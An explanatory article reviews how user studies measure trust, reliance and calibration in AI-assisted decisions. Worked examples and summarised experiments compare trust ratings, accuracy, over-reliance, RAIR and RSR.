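# Outcome measures for user studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions

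## What trust, reliance and calibration mean in these experiments

Doctors, loan officers and border guards who work with an AI system usually get a recommendation from it and make the decision themselves. Researchers study this by giving participants a series of decisions, showing them an AI's recommendation for each, and recording how they respond. Some of the recommendations are wrong, often by design. The researchers mostly want to know whether people trust the AI as much as they should, but they do not agree on how to measure this. Some ask participants to rate their trust. Others count how often participants agree with the AI, how many decisions they get right, or how many wrong recommendations they accept. Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same data depending on which measure they use.

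Suppose a participant looks at 100 pairs of photographs and answers yes or no to whether each pair shows the same person. An AI recommends an answer for each pair and is right on 80 of them. The researchers know the correct answers (the ground truth), but the participant does not. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's advice leads to a right answer when the advice is wrong and a wrong answer when it is right. Here are three imaginary participants.

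| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Chloe | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Ana and Ben get the same score, although Ana accepts all of the AI's mistakes and Ben accepts only half of them. Ben and Chloe agree with the AI equally often, but Chloe gets 12 more cases wrong. She follows 80% of the AI's correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones, so she shows no discrimination, which is the ability to tell good advice from bad.

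Accuracy in this set-up is 0.8 times the share of right advice followed, plus 0.2 times the share of wrong advice rejected. Chloe could therefore raise her score without getting better at spotting errors. If she followed the AI ten percentage points more often, still at random, her accuracy would rise by six points. A similar effect appeared in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) rose from 61.8% of decisions with a bare recommendation to 66.9% with the most detailed display. When the researchers separated right advice from wrong, they found that the displays had changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad.

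### Attitude and behaviour

The vocabulary comes from research on older kinds of automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite errors that operators make. Misuse is relying on automation too much, such as by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, much of which they traced to false alarms. They also used the term abuse for designers and managers automating a job without regard to the people left running it. The terms over-reliance and under-reliance come from misuse and disuse but apply to single pieces of advice, and Ben made each of these errors ten times.

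Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, examined failures such as that of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and that of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They concluded that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

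Research on AI advice mostly keeps this division between trust and reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes a willingness to be vulnerable from the act of following advice, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, classify over-reliance as behaviour. They also list reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trusting it, such as saving time or reducing workload. Experiments show that trust and reliance can change separately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites one in which trust stayed the same while reliance rose on complex and uncertain tasks, and another in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing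 participants' behaviour.

For Ana, trust would be her answer to a questionnaire item such as "I can depend on this system". Her reliance is 100 recommendations followed out of 100, and her accuracy is 80%. Her confidence is the probability she states that her own answer is right. Many experimenters ask for a rating from 1 to 7 instead. These ratings can show whether people feel more confident when they are right, but a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage of correct answers.

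Participants' confidence may also not match their accuracy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked participants how sure they were after an AI had contradicted them. Those who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one were no more confident than participants who made mistakes.

### Three meanings of "calibrated trust"

In its oldest sense, calibrated trust is a belief about the AI that matches its real performance. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 photographs. If Chloe estimates 80, her trust is calibrated in this sense. In Lee and See's terms, an estimate of 95 would be overtrust and an estimate of 60 would be distrust. Lee and See added two further properties because one overall figure is not enough. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the AI's capability, and specificity is how far that trust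 attaches to a particular function or moment. If the AI is right on 48 of 50 sharp photographs and 32 of 50 blurred ones, Chloe's estimate of 80 is still correct overall, but it doesn't help her decide which recommendations to doubt.

Other researchers use "calibration" to mean that a person's confidence in their final answers matches the accuracy of those answers. Chloe is right 68 times in 100, so if she states 68% confidence in every answer, she is perfectly calibrated in this sense, even though she accepted 16 of the AI's 20 errors.

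The most demanding sense is appropriate reliance, which means following each of the 80 right recommendations and rejecting each of the 20 wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a definition by Max Schemmer and colleagues that requires a person to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers use the term interchangeably with "appropriate trust", which also includes beliefs and feelings about the system.

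Chloe is calibrated in the first two senses but not the third. Ben could be the reverse, misjudging the AI's accuracy and overrating his own, and still use the advice better than she does. So a claim that an interface "calibrates trust" is hard to interpret unless its makers specify which of these they measured. Telling people how accurate an AI is, for example, affects their belief about its accuracy. In an earlier face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants followed the AI more when the experimenters implied a high accuracy rate and less when they implied a low one, although its real accuracy never changed. This changed how much they relied on the AI, but may not have changed how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice.

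### When the advice appears

Most experimenters use a two-stage protocol, in which people answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis found a protocol of this kind in 20 of their 22 studies. In a typical example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and have to pick out the features the AI highlighted, as a check that they have read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again.

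The first answer matters because people often agree with an AI without being influenced by it. Kokje and colleagues had 86 participants match faces with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one condition, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. Their unaided answers matched the AI's on 89% of the pairs it got right and 26% of the pairs it got wrong. If the experimenters had recorded only final answers, all of this agreement would have looked like reliance. A first answer also makes it possible to compute RAIR and RSR, which count only the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's prediction differed, with one right and the other wrong.

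In the concurrent protocol, the advice appears together with the case and the person answers once. Only four of the 22 studies used it (some used both protocols), though many real tools work this way because it is quicker. Its drawback is that researchers can't tell which answers the advice changed. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, notes that agreement with the AI in his recommendation-first group does not establish that the AI influenced their answers. Adding a comparison group that works without AI shows how the advice affected accuracy on average, but not whose mind it changed or on which case.

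The drawback of using two stages is that asking for a first answer changes what people do next. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders in clinical imaging. Participants who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was accurate, and rated it less useful.

In Yan's randomised experiment, two groups of trainee teachers saw twelve classroom scenarios, six with sound AI recommendations and six with misleading ones. When the advice was misleading, the group that judged before seeing it had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a correct answer. When the advice was sound, the group that judged first did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.60 to 1.13). Half of the advice was misleading, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working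 tool, so the benefit in ordinary use would be smaller than the 1.9 figure suggests. Kokje and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between concurrent advice and advice shown only after a disagreement. Still, if a product will show its advice immediately, a two-stage experiment probably understates how often its users will accept bad advice.

### Weight of advice

The two-stage protocol comes from psychological research on how people take advice from one another, where it is known as the judge-advisor system. The answers there are usually numbers, which allows a finer measure than agreed or disagreed. It is the weight of advice:

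(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the dates of historical events, then showed them another student's estimate and let them revise their answers. He calculated the weight each student gave the advice by dividing the change in their answer by the difference between the advice and their first answer. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. In his sample item, on the year the Suez Canal opened, the respondent first answers 1905 and the adviser says 1830. If the respondent then settles on 1880, the weight is (1880 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −25 / −75, or one third. Across 30 students and 15 questions, the mean weight was 0.27, well below the 0.5 that would give both opinions equal weight.

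Yaniv treats the measure as well defined only when the final answer falls between the first answer and the advice, as it did in over 95% of his cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which applies the same ratio to AI forecasts, notes that values below 0 or above 1 can occur and that the ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. For example, if the adviser had said 1904 and the respondent had moved from 1905 to 1900, the weight would be 5. In a yes-or-no task, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined when the person already agreed with the advice. Its average over the disagreements is the share of those cases in which people switched, which was 44% in the face-matching experiment.

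More importantly, weight of advice measures reliance without using the correct answer, so we can't tell whether a higher value is good or bad until we compare the answers with the truth. The canal opened in 1869. The first answer was 36 years off and the adviser's was 39 years off in the other direction, so moving a third of the way toward the adviser's answer cut the error to 11 years. Adopting the adviser's answer completely would have increased the error to 39 years.

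### Primary, secondary and exploratory outcomes

An experimenter can compute nearly all of these measures from a single data set, and many do. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of the final decision, 13 measured over-reliance, 8 measured under-reliance, and 8 measured plain agreement. When a study has many outcomes, clinical researchers rank them before it begins. The main conclusion rests on the primary outcome. Secondary outcomes, also named in advance, qualify or help explain the main result. Exploratory outcomes suggest ideas for later studies. In Yan's study, for example, the primary outcome was accuracy, which required a trainee to choose both the teaching plan and the rationale that a panel of experts had designated. The match between confidence and accuracy was secondary, and a test without AI two weeks later was exploratory.

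Researchers choose a single primary outcome partly for statistical reasons. If they test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the intervention has no effect, they still have a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The number of participants needed also depends on the outcome. Accuracy can be measured on every case, but over-reliance only on cases where the AI is wrong. In the face-matching experiments, the AI was wrong on 3 pairs in each block of 40, and Kokje and colleagues suspect that some of their comparisons on wrong advice failed for lack of data.

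Outcomes also conflict. If a redesign led Chloe to perform like Ana, her accuracy would rise from 68 to 80, but she would also accept 20 AI errors instead of 16. The designers could choose to report this as a success or as a safety problem.

In Kokje and colleagues' study, participants accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions when it appeared alongside the faces, and in 0.9% when it appeared only after their first answer disagreed with the AI's prediction. By that count, delaying the advice cut over-reliance by more than half. But in a further 1.92% of decisions in the delayed condition, the participant's first answer matched a wrong AI prediction, so no advice appeared. Including those, 2.82% of decisions in the delayed condition ended in agreement with an AI error, which is more than with concurrent advice. A study plan that names "over-reliance" as the primary outcome therefore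 also has to state whether errors that the person and the AI made independently count towards it.

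## Trust ratings compared with behaviour: a 2020 study of AI explanations

Designers often attach an explanation to an AI's recommendation, hoping that people will make better use of the advice. Many have judged these explanations just by asking people how much they trust the AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such ratings can safely replace observing people's decisions. They compared two styles of explanation, and participants gave higher ratings to the style that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

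### Judging the fat on a plate

Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI gave one of two kinds of explanation. "Inductive" explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar, and participants had to work out what the plates had in common. "Deductive" explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. For example, by comparing the photographs, a participant could notice that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

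The first experiment used a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the real decision. The researchers told participants the true fat content of each plate and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 24 plates. The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the data of 183 who passed simple attention checks. Everyone saw 12 plates with each kind of explanation and, after each set, rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5.

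In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw a recommendation with an explanation. Those 65 again saw 12 plates with each kind of explanation.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: mean trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
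| Own decision: mean trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When participants made their own decisions, they trusted the AI more if it listed ingredients than if it showed example photographs, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists overall. But with ingredient lists, they gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 52% of the plates it got wrong, compared with 37% with example photographs. The difference in how often they followed correct advice was small and not statistically significant.

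Total accuracy would have hidden this. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates, as in the first experiment, the percentages in the table give a total accuracy of about 74% with photographs and 73% with lists. The gap between how often participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice shows the difference more clearly. It was 41 percentage points with photographs and 29 with lists.

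The ratings did correctly indicate that explanations helped. Participants who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw recommendations alone (3.56 against 3.17), and they also got more plates right (74% against 68%). But a designer who looked only at the ratings would have picked the kind of explanation that let more errors through.

The comparison on wrong advice is based on little data. In the first experiment, the AI made three errors in each set of 12 plates. If the second experiment did the same, each of the 65 participants saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is a less likely explanation.

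### Why the proxy task gave a different ranking

Participants who predicted the AI's answers (the proxy task) trusted it more when its explanations used photographs, while those who made their own decisions (the real task) trusted it more when they used lists of ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they rated the lists as more demanding, so they may have preferred the easier photographs. In the real task, participants could accept the recommendation without studying the explanation, and a list may have made the AI look competent even if they didn't check it. This is a conjecture, because the researchers reported ratings of mental demand only for the proxy task.

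Oddly, the trust ratings from the proxy task favoured the photographs, which turned out to be better for catching errors. This could only be learned by running the real task, as participants' success at predicting the AI did not indicate it. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* makes the broader complaint that researchers test explanations against criteria unconnected with any particular task.

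A third, smaller study showed how easily the ratings could change. The researchers asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as the proxy-task participants had. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking made people examine the explanations more carefully. It may have, but these participants were very few and also differed from the online workers in education and background.

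### What goes into a trust questionnaire

A rating of a single statement is a crude measure of trust. Psychologists usually combine ratings of several statements, because people can misread any one of them and because researchers can then check whether the answers are consistent. A well-known example is the scale for trust in automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust. Participants rated how closely each word was related to those ideas and judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar items, and wrote statements based on the groups.

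The scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers commonly reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust, which is debatable because an operator can find a machine dependable and still be wary of it.

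To validate a scale, researchers need evidence that it measures what they intend. They usually begin with internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to different statements go together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For 12 statements with equal variances and an average correlation of r between them, it is

alpha = 12r / (1 + 11r)

If the twelve statements in a trust scale have an average correlation of 0.4, Cronbach's alpha is about 0.89, which most researchers would consider high. But twelve statements about how much people like a system could produce the same alpha. Researchers therefore also check whether scores fall when the system gets worse, and whether they differ from scores for liking or familiarity. To forecast behaviour with the scale, they also have to compare scores with what people later do.

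Jian and colleagues' method gives some assurance that the statements cover what people mean by trust. But their participants judged words rather than a machine they had just used, so the study could not show that someone who scores 6 will follow more advice than someone who scores 4. The statements may also suit some systems better than others. "The system provides security" makes sense for an alarm but is hard to apply to an AI that estimates the fat in a cake.

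A high trust score shows that people report a favourable attitude, and a randomised experiment can show that a design caused it, but the score doesn't show that the system deserves that attitude. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. Researchers also can't tell whether a score is too high, because no point on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to the food AI's 75% accuracy.

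### Acting on advice from a distrusted source

Even a better questionnaire would measure only attitude, and Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. For example, a clerk whose employer requires the software has little choice.

The food experiment also gives a rough idea of how much agreement with the AI may only reflect views that people already held. Participants without an AI got 46% of the plates right. If they were equally accurate on the plates the AI got right and those it got wrong, their answers would have matched those of an AI with 75% accuracy on 48% of plates (0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.54) without any advice. With ingredient lists, participants agreed with the AI on about 74% of plates by the same calculation, so much of that agreement may not have come from the advice. Buçinca and colleagues did not collect participants' answers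 before showing them the advice, so they could not separate agreement caused by the advice from agreement that would have occurred anyway.

More recently, Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Ненавидите нейросети?* for a Russian news site. Participants could win or lose real money. They first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then made a provisional investment, received advice from a human or an AI chosen at random, and could change the amount. In all three experiments, AI advice changed their investments about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment where the researchers also measured trust, people with less trust in AI were more likely to prefer a human adviser,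 but AI advice influenced them no less than it influenced others.

Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the advice it gives them, but that they take recommendations that look useful. The researchers did not test whether the recommendations were good, so it is unclear whether people were right to take them.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, an earlier poster by the same pair (Musso, 2023), gives more detail on two experiments that may be among the three. The 138 participants in the first and 578 in the second rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average in the first was 56.78, only slightly on the human side. Such a mild preference might not change behaviour much even if people acted on it consistently. On average, participants moved 43% of the way from their first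 investment towards the advice, and those with strong preferences took more advice from the source they favoured. In a conference abstract with the same main title, Musso (2024) suggested that preference and the use of advice are "independent of each other". That seems too strong, because the abstract also reports the result for people with strong preferences.

Trust ratings can also differ when behaviour does not. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Neither kind of adviser had a detectable effect on donations, so there was little influence for the trust ratings to predict.

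Whether people take AI and human advice equally is not settled. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect". The investment results may therefore depend on the task or on how convincing the particular advice was.

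### The case for keeping trust scales

Musso and Kappes assigned the advisers at random. This was the right way to measure the influence of advice, but it meant participants couldn't choose their adviser, which was the decision that trust seemed to affect most. Outside the laboratory, someone who prefers a human can go to one and never see the AI's recommendation.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports a separate set of three paid experiments, in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. An experimenter who measured only how often people followed the advice would have expected them to welcome the AI. Asking participants about their attitudes beforehand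 would probably have predicted their choice better.

The best argument for trust scales is that they may help to predict adoption and disuse, because people often decide whether to use a system before they have seen its advice. The evidence for this is indirect. Most of it concerns preferences between advisers, and a validated trust scale might predict choices better or worse than those preferences do. Asking people directly what they intend to do may predict their choices better than a trust scale. In Musso's second experiment, participants' stated intention to take advice was a better predictor of how much advice they took than their preference between advisers.

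General opinions about AI are a weaker guide to behaviour. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. A comparison of countries can't show whether the fearful people are the ones using AI, but Kappes sees a similar pattern among young people, who use it more than their elders and view it more negatively. A person can worry about what AI will do to society and still find it useful for homework. A questionnaire item about one system and one task, like the statement about fat content, avoids some of this confusion.

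Trust scales also record beliefs that behaviour alone can't reveal. Two nurses may both accept an alarm system's warnings, one because she believes them and the other because hospital rules require it. If the rules change, the two nurses may behave differently. The hospital could use low trust scores to anticipate that staff will ignore the alarms once they are free to do so, and could then interview them to find out why.

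A trust score can be the primary outcome when the research question is about attitude itself, such as whether a company's advertising makes people trust its chatbot more, or whether patients lose trust in a clinic that uses AI. A study of adoption would do better to make actual use the primary outcome, if the researchers can observe it, and treat trust as a possible reason for that use. If the claim is that an AI explanation helps people make better decisions, the primary outcome has to come from their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using trust ratings to complement performance measures. In their experiment, that would have meant reporting both that people preferred the ingredient lists and that they caught fewer errors with them.

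## Counting over-reliance and under-reliance: a trial of ways to present chatbot advice

Many chatbots come with a standing reminder to check their answers. The reminder can make people warier of right answers as well as wrong ones, so a test of whether it helps has to count both effects. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) counted both in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, a pre-registered experiment with 400 people that tested a reminder and two other ways of presenting a chatbot's advice. All three reduced over-reliance in some of the analyses. Only the reminder improved the use of advice overall, and only on one of two tasks.

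The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and chose between them at random, aiming for a balance, so they, not GPT-4o, determined how often the advice was wrong.

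The baseline group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation. A second group saw the same text followed by a request to verify it. A third saw the text with pink or red highlighting on some words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group's text didn't state the answer. On the logic questions, it gave reasons for one option without naming it, and on the jar questions, it left out the last step of the calculation.

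The entry *appropriate reliance on llm* in Prolific's online research catalogue lists the published version in the proceedings of the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

### Eight patterns and three sets of labels

Suppose Dan judges 100 pairs of photographs with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Before seeing the advice, he is right on 50 of those 80 pairs and on 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. So he and the AI disagree on 42 pairs, 30 where the AI is right and 12 where he is right. After seeing the advice, he switches to the right answer on 18 of the 30 and keeps his right answer on 9 of the 12. When the AI agrees with him, he never changes his mind.

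The designers then add a warning, and Dan becomes more reluctant to switch. He accepts the AI's correction on only 12 of the 30 pairs, but he keeps his answer on 11 of the 12 pairs where he was right and the AI was wrong.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling them in the research they reviewed.

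| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Dan's cases | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
| wrong, wrong, right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong, right, wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 12 | 18 |
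| wrong, right, right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance | 18 | 12 |
| right, wrong, wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance | 3 | 1 |
| right, wrong, right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 9 | 11 |
| right, right, wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
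| right, right, right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance | 50 | 50 |

Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, in which only the advice and the final answer matter. Another ten took the appropriateness view from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), in which only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed count. If the AI confirms a person's answer and the person keeps it, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they drop an answer the AI has just confirmed, the change is hard to describe as reliance on either.

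The remaining two studies used the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to separate an AI's benefits to people's decisions from its harms. Its vocabulary is awkward, since "beneficial over-reliance" means accepting an AI's correction when it is right, which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance.

### When over-reliance and accuracy both fall

Researchers calculate most measures of reliance from these eight counts. The last column below shows how many studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used each measure.

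| Measure | Calculation | Dan | With the warning | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers / all cases | 77/100 | 73/100 | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice / all cases | 79/100 | 71/100 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / first disagreements | 21/42 | 13/42 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 11/20 | 9/20 | 13 |
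| Under-reliance | right advice rejected / all right advice | 12/80 | 18/80 | 8 |
| RAIR | switches to the right answer / cases first wrong with right advice | 18/30 = 0.60 | 12/30 = 0.40 | 10 |
| RSR | right answers kept / cases first right with wrong advice | 9/12 = 0.75 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 9 |

A designer who had made over-reliance the primary outcome would report that the warning worked, because over-reliance fell from 55% to 45%. But Dan now gets four more pairs wrong, because he accepts two fewer of the AI's mistakes and rejects six more of its corrections. The warning could still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, but these counts don't measure harm.

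The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were right on only 50 of the 100 pairs and all of Dan's rates stayed the same, the warning would raise his accuracy slightly, from 65 to about 66. As in Yan's experiment, a high share of wrong advice can make an intervention look more useful than it would be in practice.

The traditional count of over-reliance also includes cases where the participant had already reached the same wrong answer as the AI. Of the 11 wrong recommendations that Dan followed, eight matched an answer he had already given. Even a perfect warning could not have brought his over-reliance below 8 in 20 unless it also made him doubt answers on which he and the AI agreed.

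A percentage for "over-reliance" is almost impossible to interpret without its formula, because researchers don't agree on what to divide by. In their main text, Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which for Dan is 11 of 20 cases, or 55%. In their appendix, they count only the right answers that a person gave up because of the AI and divide by all first disagreements, which for Dan is 3 of 42, or 7%. A researcher who used the complement of RSR would report 3 of 12, or 25%.

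### Reading RAIR and RSR together

A high RSR can mean that people recognise bad advice, or just that they rarely change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues faced this problem in their own experiment. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced it.

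Without highlighting, RSR was 72% and RAIR was only 30%. This means that when participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time if it was wrong and 30% of the time if it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong, but participants hardly distinguished between good and bad advice and were reluctant to take either.

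With highlighting, participants accepted 39% of the right corrections and 31% of the wrong ones, so they seemed a little better at telling them apart. The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues also set a stricter test, which required people with AI advice to do better than both the AI alone and people alone. Neither group passed it. Participants with highlighting reached 56% accuracy, not significantly higher than the 54% for their own first answers.

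### Results of the trial: the logic questions

Bo and colleagues analysed the 87% of logic answers where the participant and the chatbot had first disagreed.

| | Baseline | Reminder | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Participants followed wrong advice significantly less often when the chatbot's text had highlighting or left out the answer. They also followed right advice less often, by 14 percentage points with highlighting and 8 when the answer was left out. Bo and colleagues found neither drop significant, but the experiment was too small to rule them out. Across all groups, participants were wrong at first and the advice was right in about 26% of cases, or roughly 52 answers per group. With so few answers, a difference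 would have to be nearly 20 points to be statistically significant.

The reminder was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), which Bo and colleagues use as their overall measure of appropriate reliance. The evidence for this improvement is weak. Neither of the two percentages behind the ratio changed significantly by itself, and a standard correction for comparing three interventions with the baseline would require a p-value below 0.017. The researchers decided in advance not to correct for multiple comparisons, and they acknowledge that doing so could have changed the result. None of the interventions significantly changed accuracy compared with the baseline.

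The ratio is also a doubtful measure of success. Dan's warning doubled it, from 2.4 (0.60/0.25) to 4.8 (0.40/0.083), while his accuracy fell. When people already follow very little wrong advice, following slightly less can raise the ratio sharply, even when they also turn down many right corrections.

LSAT questions have five answer options, so a person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, which is impossible in Dan's yes-or-no task. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance, and they count keeping a wrong answer against wrong advice as correct self-reliance. They reason that the advice would not have helped, and that a person who keeps thinking may at least learn something. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of RSR, so the two papers' RSR figures are not comparable.

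Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen the right answer when either they or the chatbot had it. Nobody could do that in practice, so some researchers prefer to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has only the information they had.

### Results of the trial: the jars

For the jars, Bo and colleagues counted advice as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate. If someone guessed 200 for the jar of 403 chickpeas, advice of 300 would count as helpful even though it was wrong. They excluded cases where the estimate and the advice were already close.

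They then tried three thresholds for how far a person must move towards the advice to count as relying on it. Participants relied on the advice in 80% of cases if any movement counted, 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and 33% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

No intervention significantly improved the ratio at any threshold. Leaving out the final answer had the largest effects. At the loosest threshold, it significantly cut the use of both unhelpful advice (from 85% to 57%) and helpful advice (from 91% to 67%). Participants had to do a little arithmetic to find out what the chatbot recommended, and some may not have done it. At the halfway threshold, participants in this group followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, 45% of the time.

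With the reminder, participants were less likely to adopt unhelpful advice completely (21% against 32%), but there was no significant change at the looser thresholds. A researcher using only one threshold could therefore have found either that the reminder reduced over-reliance on this task or that it had no detectable effect.

The advice did not improve the estimates overall. The average error was 46% of the true number before the advice and 47% after, which is unsurprising given how much of the advice was bad.

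Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how appropriately they relied on the advice. They rated the baseline advice highest for accuracy and helpfulness and the highlighted text lowest, although on the logic questions the baseline group followed wrong advice most often. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that it would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

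### Why researchers ask for a first answer

Experimenters need a participant's first answer to identify the disagreements that RAIR and RSR count. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason to ask for it. When a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because of an AI, the advice harms that doctor in a way that it doesn't harm a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone.

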